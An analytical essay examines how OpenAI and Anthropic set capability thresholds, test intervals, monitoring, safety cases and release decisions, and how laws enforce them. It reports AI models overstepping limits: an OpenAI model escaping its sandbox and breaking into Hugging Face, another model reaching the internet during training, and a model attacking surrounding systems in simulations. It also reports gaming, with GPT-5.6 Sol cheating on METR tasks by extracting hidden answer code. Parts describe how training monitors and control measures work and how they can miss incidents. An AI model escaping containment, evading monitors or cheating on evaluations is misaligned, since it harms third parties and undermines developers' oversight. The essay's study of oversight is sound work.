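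Even first internal use can be too late a milestone. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still being tested, and in September another model reached the live internet during training. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. During training, when it is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies most on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, it relies more on alignment and system-level controls.

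In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a milestone during training that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this standard aspirational, though by November it said it had introduced safety cases into its process. The approach resembles the stage gates used in defence procurement and drug development.

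### Why Critical safeguards start earlier

OpenAI's High level covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The novice needs access to the model, so safeguards against misuse can wait until deployment. Security controls are needed earlier because someone could steal the model before its release. For High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that is good at hacking might get around the sandbox and the monitoring that the company uses to control every other risk.

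OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level because they create a new kind of threat and can cause harm without a customer's involvement. A model that can carry out novel attacks on well-defended systems could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure. A model that fully automates AI research would have its main effect inside the company, where it could produce new capabilities faster than staff could assess them.

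To apply this rule, the company has to recognise a Critical model before it has finished building it. OpenAI's framework allows for this by covering models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level, but safeguards that depend on a forecast will be missing whenever the forecast is too low. This worked reasonably well with Astra. Constantin reports that OpenAI had new monitoring on all of Astra's tool use from August 7, and OpenAI announced on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It didn't work with the model that broke into Hugging Face. Pachocki said monitoring wasn't running because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

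### How far a model moves between tests

The right interval between tests depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/4), which is about 1.7 after three months and 2.8 after six.

If a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour tasks, it needs an alert threshold low enough that no model just below it can reach the 40-hour level before the next test.

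| Months between tests | Growth between tests | Highest safe alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2-fold | 34 hours |
| 3 | 1.7-fold | 24 hours |
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 14 hours |
| 12 | 8-fold | 5 hours |

Testing every three months looks clearly better than testing every six only if the tests are equally good. Suppose rushed testers bring out less of the model's ability and understate the length of the tasks it can complete by a factor of 1.7. A model that can complete 24-hour tasks then appears to manage only 14-hour ones, so the company still needs the 14-hour alert threshold and gets no extra warning from running twice as many tests.

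The calculation also assumes steady growth, but a new model can be far ahead of the old one on its first day. Intervals suit gradual gains, such as those from better prompting and fine-tuning of an existing model. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured these gains in calendar time because the company had no better way to estimate their effect.

Readers of published reports face a longer gap than testers do. Anthropic can leave six months between Risk Reports, and each report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the information in the previous one may be about seven months old, which is enough time for 3.4-fold growth at the same rate. Anthropic shortens this gap when it judges a new model significantly more capable or risky and publishes an analysis between reports.

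### Anthropic's 2024 compliance review

In its October 2024 review of its first policy, Anthropic reported two shortcomings besides the three-day delay and the missing sixfold buffer. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation without changing the policy, although an ambiguous rule could be read as requiring a policy change. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

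The three-day delay is the easiest to verify, because it only requires comparing two dates, but it is also the least important. Even if task length doubled every four months, it would grow by less than 2% in three days, and Anthropic says the extra time improved the tests.

The missing buffer matters more because a test on today's model is supposed to cover the period until the next test. With a sixfold buffer, a company that tests again after a fourfold rise in effective compute does so before it has used up the buffer. Without the buffer, it could test on time, find the model below the threshold, and still build a model that exceeds the threshold before the next test.

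Checking a buffer, however, requires predicting how a larger model would perform, so an outsider can't do it from dates alone. Anthropic had only observation and rough estimates for making that prediction. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality, and it replaced the buffer with informal estimates. Since the February 2026 rewrite, the fixed interval has applied to Risk Reports rather than to tests.

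Given the arithmetic above, the longer interval seems to have been a reasonable trade-off. Replacing the buffer was harder to avoid, since a company can't follow a rule it doesn't know how to satisfy. But an informal estimate is hard to prove wrong, so a later review would be less likely to find a breach even if the company knew no more about its next model.

### When counting work is reasonable

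Developers report a lot of work, including risk reports, red-team exercises and external reviews. They also report inputs, which are the resources used for an activity, such as staff time or computing power.

Counting work makes sense when the company controls the work and an outsider can audit it. Anthropic can promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it does. A promise that nobody will find a jailbreak would depend on the attackers. Counting work is also useful when the harm is very rare, since there will probably be no catastrophes this year whether the work was good or bad.

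About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes". For example, a reviewer could check whether at least 200 employees had received the full Risk Report, or whether the public version disclosed each redaction. Such checks make it harder for a company to drop a commitment unnoticed. But Anthropic could pass all of them even if its report rated a dangerous model as low risk, as long as the report was on time and properly circulated.

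Unlike the regular review, a separate external review assesses whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound and how high the risk is. Anthropic has to commission one only in the case shown in the table, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. Anthropic explains this limit by saying that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for this more substantive kind of review, which it treats as an experiment.

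A count of activities is misleading if a company can raise it without improving the result. Ten red-team exercises achieve little if nobody fixes the weaknesses they reveal. Anthropic's security research goal originally had a similar flaw, because the company could meet it by starting a single project.

The 20% computing overhead of OpenAI's monitoring measures an input rather than a result. Constantin calls it the only number to which anyone can hold OpenAI. The overhead is substantial, which is some evidence that the company is serious. But a more efficient monitor that caught the same incidents with 10% overhead would make OpenAI look half as careful. An average can also hide a run with no monitoring. If a company's overhead were 22% on nine equally large training runs and zero on a tenth, the average would still be about 20%, and the tenth run might be the one that goes wrong.

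Detection time is more informative. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the real incident in September, the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

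The September result is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI built the new system after the Hugging Face incident and knew what it had to catch. However, an incident that nobody notices has no detection time, so the average detection time could be short even if the system missed most incidents. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from its training environment. If it published the share of these attempts that its monitors caught, outsiders would have a figure that included the misses.

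A count of external reviews can also make them look better than the details do. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

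Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but says the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how any redactions limit its conclusions. These terms are useful, but counting the four signed agreements doesn't measure how much access the evaluators get.

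### Releases and completed evaluations

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers while rating it Critical for cybersecurity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Like the earlier release of GPT-6 Astra, this release shows that OpenAI accepted the remaining risk for those users under the safeguards in place. It doesn't show that the model would be harmless if other people used it, although people often take a release as evidence that a model is safe.

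Developers may also judge a release relative to the models others have already released. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, Google can count that in favor of releasing its own. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. A developer could therefore release a model because it adds little to a risk that is already high. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when it thinks this is true of its own models.

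A period without incidents after release gives only weak reassurance about rare harms. If severe incidents occur independently at a steady rate, six months without one rules out only rates above about six a year, at 95% confidence.

Readers can just as easily mistake a completed evaluation for a passed one. Completing an evaluation produces results, which may be bad. After reading them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs further study. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. A developer could truthfully say "We have completed our evaluations" in all of these cases. The word "pass" is also confusing because a model that does well on a test of dangerous capabilities gives its developer a reason to worry.

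A reassuring result may also come from a weak test. Some of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations omitted techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can make ten has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that allowed the model one attempt per task would have completed its evaluation, but the score would understate the attacker's chances by a factor of more than four.

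## How thresholds are tied to decisions

After a developer tests a model, someone has to decide whether the model has reached a threshold and what the company will do about it. Frameworks often describe one part of this process precisely and leave the next part open, which can delay or weaken the response.

### From a reading to an action

The table breaks the process into seven steps and shows what version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides at each one for its Critical level in cybersecurity.

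| Step | Question | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | What did the tests show? | Scores on automated tests, with cut-offs set in advance, and closer study where needed |
| Determination | Has the model reached the threshold? | A judgement on all the evidence |
| Person who decides | Who has the final say? | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Response | What does the company have to do? | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
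| Deadline | By when? | None |
| Exceptions | When may it do something else? | When a rival has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards, on certain conditions |
| Public record | What do outsiders learn? | For major releases, the test results and the reasons for the decision, with redactions |

OpenAI states exactly who decides. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision and can do so without the group. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The main check on the chief executive is the board, which can reverse decisions but would probably do so after the fact.

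Other companies are vaguer about who decides. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of 2025 frameworks, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google names three councils as examples but doesn't specify which one has the final say.

OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for determining whether a model with a worrying score has crossed a threshold. Since the halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, a company could postpone it by taking longer to decide. OpenAI partly reduces this risk by starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination. It can also ask the Safety Advisory Group to handle an urgent case quickly.

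OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much tighter rule for monitoring the company's training runs. If the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The Chinese site IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of the order.

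This rule covers nearly every step, and its default is to stop the activity unless someone can show that it's safe to continue. Such a default is easier to accept for a single training run than for a whole model, because a mistaken pause might delay work by hours instead of weeks. But a company could use the same structure with a longer deadline.

The people who carry out a step can also change while the framework stays the same. According to the Russian site iXBT, citing the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided its work among other teams. The team had assessed the most severe risks. The formal decision process did not change, because the framework assigns that role to the Safety Advisory Group. Within about two weeks, OpenAI had its first model that might qualify as Critical.

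### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a firm finding

Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden on the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic couldn't show this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That threshold covered giving significant help to people with a basic technical background.

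Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 gave such help, but the model had more knowledge of the subject than earlier ones, and the company needed further study to settle the question. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards its policy attached to the threshold, and called this a precautionary and provisional step.

The safeguards were classifiers that screened conversations in real time for help with these weapons, and security controls that protected the weights. Anthropic reported more than 100 of these controls, including approval by two people for access and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, these limits give the company more time to notice a theft.

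The open question about Opus 4 did not delay the safeguards, because the policy specified what Anthropic should do when it was unsure. But the required safeguards were less firm than the rule for when they applied. About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, criticised the company for lowering the requirement just before it had to meet it. The change may have been reasonable, since trusted insiders are among the hardest attackers to stop, but outsiders can't be expected to assume that the timing was a coincidence.

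### Claude Opus 4.6: a finding that rested on opinion

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, the company's threshold at the time for automated research. A model reached this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 did so well on the company's automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out.

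Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought that Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. The company concluded that the model was below the threshold, but conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

Even if the 16 respondents were a random sample, a result of 0 out of 16 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of all staff disagreeing. A larger survey would narrow that range but would still measure opinion. The respondents were worth asking because they knew the work well, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

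Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 because it was unsure about the model, but it resolved its doubt about Opus 4.6 by finding that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold. If it had found that Opus 4.6 reached the threshold, it would have had to write an "affirmative case". *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the requirement, which was to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The sabotage risk report Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 covers much of the same material, so the public still got most of what that finding would have produced.

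However, that report fulfilled a separate promise. The threshold itself required nothing once Anthropic had decided that the model was below it. Less than three weeks later, the company replaced AI R&D-4 in version 3.0 of its policy.

### Astra: from doubt to release in 27 days

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

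Over the next 25 days, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

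Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that, when someone opened a web file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The published evidence doesn't quite match the definition. Part of the definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the announcement describes only a few targets. OpenAI presumably had more evidence than it published. It could have asked for further study, but it confirmed the level on September 1, which was the more cautious decision.

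OpenAI's response is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the word used in the framework is "halt". OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this complied with the framework depends on two points the framework leaves open.

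One question is whether a company that can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold must act as though it has. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions that the company has done this before "out of an abundance of caution", but doesn't commit it to doing so again. If OpenAI had to treat Astra the same way, the halt was due on August 7; otherwise, it was due on September 1, when the company believed its safeguards were already sufficient.

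It is also unclear what counts as having specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. *Path to Astra* describes the aims of safeguards at the Critical level, which must robustly prevent attackers from using the model for serious attacks and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. One could argue that OpenAI had specified enough when it announced its stricter controls on August 7, so the condition for ending the halt was met before the halt began, or that a description of aims isn't a standard. OpenAI may have had a detailed internal document, but outsiders can't tell from what it published when a halt should have started or ended.

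A complete halt would also have hindered safety work. During the slowdown, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. It also prioritised safety and alignment work in the move to more secure environments. A rule that stopped all of this work would have delayed the evidence needed to lift the halt.

Part of the slowdown, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release, was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for incidents and only requires the company to review its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working. The pause therefore went further than the framework required, while the response to the possible Critical level arguably did less than it required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling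 risks* (2026) called the Astra slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and began releasing Astra on September 3. At first, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. For other users, OpenAI strengthened Astra's training to refuse harmful requests and used classifiers that monitored its reasoning and actions and could stop it.

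The announcement includes two results for these safeguards:

- On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

Both are large improvements. But under its framework, OpenAI also sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, the level of performance it has to reach. The announcement does not include these thresholds, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI needed 91.5% or would have accepted 80%. The combined rate is more useful because the other 8.5% of requests still had to get past the classifiers. OpenAI also left the detailed test results for the system card, due at launch two days later, so outsiders had almost no time to examine the decision before it took effect.

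### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI expected, but did not commit, to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. That expectation turned out to be wrong. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's level, it still linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 announcement of version 2.

OpenAI had promised a new version two weeks earlier. It wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, but gave no date. On September 28, it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. Its long description of those practices on November 18 covers each stage from training to release. At the start of December 2026, there was no sign that OpenAI had published the new version.

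OpenAI previously monitored mainly internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wants stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, in addition to its safety reviews between stages.

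These changes would fill a gap, because version 2 mostly concerns deployment decisions. But they may also weaken oversight by the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 2, the group receives a report on every covered model before deployment, whereas OpenAI wrote in November that the group "may" review its determinations. Perhaps the November wording refers only to the additional reviews during training. A published framework could clarify this, define the Critical standard, and state what the company has to do when it can't rule out a threshold.

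### Exceptions for what rivals do

Before OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to a rival's careless release, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also announce the change and share information showing that its own safeguards are still more protective.

OpenAI's framework also lets rivals' releases affect its ordinary judgements about safeguards. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. The conditions above don't apply here, so the group could accept weaker safeguards partly because a similar model was already available. The public would learn this only if OpenAI gave it as a reason for the release.

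OpenAI has good reason to consider rivals' models, because blocking a request does little good if an attacker can get the same help from one of them. This holds only while the rival model remains available and is at least as useful to the attacker.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a careless release has raised the yearly chance of a certain attack to 2%, and five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.1 percentage points. Each can fairly describe its own contribution as small, but together they raise the chance to 2.5%, a quarter higher than before. To avoid this, a developer would have to estimate the effect of others using the same exception, as well as the effect of its own model.

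Anthropic has gradually loosened its rule on pausing. In its first policy, in 2023, it committed to pause training or delay release whenever it lacked the safeguards the policy required. By 2025, it had reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Lowering them would have required it to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

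Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework dropped the general pledge to pause. According to TIME, Anthropic now commits to delay development only if its leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that stopping model training while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone.

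Anthropic's leaders judge both conditions themselves. They are least likely to think they have a clear lead when the race is close, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. The pledge to delay is therefore weakest when outsiders would most want it. But nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge, since the company never publicly invoked it. A company that would have abandoned such a promise under pressure is also more honest if it says so beforehand.

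Anthropic still delayed its pretraining run in November 2026 after dropping the pledge, but outsiders could not have counted on that delay.

### The case for binding rules and the case for discretion

People who favour binding rules point out that a company writes its framework when little is at stake. By the time a model nears a threshold and the framework has to be applied, the company has spent heavily on the model, customers are waiting, and the people who want to release it may know more about it than anyone who wants to hold it back. A firm rule gives the cautious side a commitment to cite. The ASL-3 protections are the best example, since they were a condition of release.

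Binding rules also help other companies, because a developer can wait more easily if it knows that its rivals will have to wait too. OpenAI made this argument in November 2026, when it proposed common standards. According to InfoCom, the company wrote that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Its proposal left open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do.

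The argument for discretion is that rules written early often cover the wrong events. No threshold covered the break-in at Hugging Face. According to IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after another model reached the internet during training in September. No threshold required this pause. A company concerned only with complying with its framework might have found nothing in it about such incidents and carried on.

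A rule can also be too strict, and Anthropic argues that this happens when a careful developer has to stop alone. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly rivals would catch up, and on whether a visible pause would push them or their governments to act. Anthropic knows more than outsiders about the first question, but it also has a strong interest in the answer.

How companies behave when a rule becomes inconvenient matters most, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's rule led to safeguards on time for Opus 4, though the company eased one requirement first. With Astra, the most drastic response in OpenAI's framework became a selective slowdown. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that companies are more likely to follow a rule that requires a demanding but tolerable response than one that requires them to stop everything.

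This is a reason to bind a company to a procedure and a default but let it choose its tests and safeguards. For instance, OpenAI could commit to treating a model as Critical unless it rules that level out within 14 days of the first worrying result. Under that rule, it would have had to treat Astra as Critical by about August 20, 12 days before it confirmed the level. It could still have decided what evidence would rule that level out.

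Deadlines are more useful for starting a response than for ending one. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, set no date for resuming the paused training runs and said the runs had to meet the new requirements first. That is a good rule for ending a pause, because a fixed date would let work resume even if the safeguards were not ready, but it works only if the company has written the requirements down.

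### What the law adds

A company can ignore its own framework and face only some embarrassment, unless a law requires it to comply. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice describes one way to do so. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

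| Law | Does it require thresholds? | Does the company have to follow its own framework? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign the Code: measurable risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk | Yes, for signatories | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The framework has to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds | Yes | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
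| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Yes | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

These laws all let developers choose the capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, but make it harder for them to ignore the thresholds they choose.

The European Code comes closest to covering all the steps in the first table. Signatories have to define tiers of model capability, including at least one above what the model has reached. They also have to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and may proceed only if they find that it is. But they write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it. The company is still bound by the AI Act but can show in another way that it complies.

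OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the European and Californian requirements. It covers harm on a much smaller scale than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. For each model, OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This record is more useful than a statement that the risk is low, because a regulator can see from it what to watch for.

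The coverage is uneven, though. Cybersecurity has three tiers, and the highest repeats the definition of the Critical level. OpenAI describes no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach exploratory, although manipulation is one of the four risks the Code lists.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, but the company names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Californian law. The Frontier Governance Framework's rules on accepting risk don't include that halt and allow development to continue whenever the remaining risk is acceptable. If California's duty to comply covers only the named document, OpenAI could break its promise to halt without breaching that duty. The attorney general could respond that the two documents belong together, since OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework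 "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes and explains any material change within 30 days. The law therefore restricts companies from quietly ignoring their promises, but not from openly weakening them. It separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company cannot legally claim to follow a rule it has abandoned.

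In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that went further. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed the release. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The ban would have let courts decide whether a release was too dangerous, but they would have had little guidance on what "unreasonable" means for a new kind of risk.

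Outside assessment in the United States still depends mostly on voluntary agreements. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its contracts with four evaluators to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments. The contracts limit what becomes public. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

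In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Whatever laws the suit relies on, it shows that Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is willing to take a leading developer to court.

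## Measurement problems in AI and in other programmes

A rule that makes a company act on a test result is useful only if the result is accurate. Several well-known AI measurements of 2026 depended heavily on choices that most readers never saw, such as how the testers scored cheating or how much of its own earlier reasoning a model could reread. Drug regulators, aviation authorities, aid agencies and defence ministries have dealt with similar problems for decades, and some of their remedies would work for AI.

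### Scoring rules

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model kept cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

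METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals 18 months of progress. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. An earlier METR estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ranged from 75 to 350 minutes, which is wide but still usable.

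Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with days of work when it only found a shortcut. Leaving cheating attempts out meant METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

The best rule also depends on whether the threat model is automated research or hacking, because finding a hidden answer is evidence that a model can hack but not that it can do research.

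METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That conclusion is probably right, but METR based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on the test it had set out to run.

If a company had set an alert threshold of 24 hours, the model would not have triggered the alert under METR's standard scoring rule but would have under the other two. A company that chose its scoring rule after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the alert was triggered.

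Before anyone sees the results of a drug trial, the company running it guards against this by naming a primary endpoint (an outcome that the drug has to improve to win approval) and the method for analysing it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses an analogy to explain the danger of having several endpoints. If there is a 10% chance of rain today and a 10% chance tomorrow, the chance of rain on at least one day is close to 20%. Similarly, a company that can pick from many outcomes has a good chance of finding one that looks favourable by luck. FDA guidance also discusses trying other methods on the same endpoint after the prespecified method has succeeded, which is much less of a problem because the main result is already settled.

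Some patients in clinical trials take another medicine during the trial, which is comparable to an AI model cheating on a test. Researchers can count these patients as failures, use their results anyway, or leave them out. Leaving them out is often the worst choice, because patients who need extra medicine tend to differ from the rest.

Fixing the rule in advance transfers well to AI. METR already had a standard rule, so it could identify 11.3 hours as the standard result and publish the other results beside it. Developers could likewise set a standard rule for the tests behind their thresholds, publish the results under other rules, and explain in writing any case in which another reasonable rule would have changed the decision.

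But fixing a rule in advance doesn't make the result accurate. Such a rule works in a drug trial when few patients take another medicine, but if most of them did, the trial's result would be unreliable too. Patients also don't try to exploit flaws in how they are measured, whereas a more capable model may find more ways to cheat. All three rules count cheating as success when testers fail to notice it.

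### Test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what information the model can retain. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories instead of letting them overflow.

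| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores are for different effort settings as well as different harnesses. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Effort greatly affects the score with the Standard harness but hardly changes it with the Provider Adapter. Oddly, with the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 ranges from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the harness and effort setting, so it is ambiguous unless both are reported.

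OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI switched on the two settings it uses in its own products, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its point.

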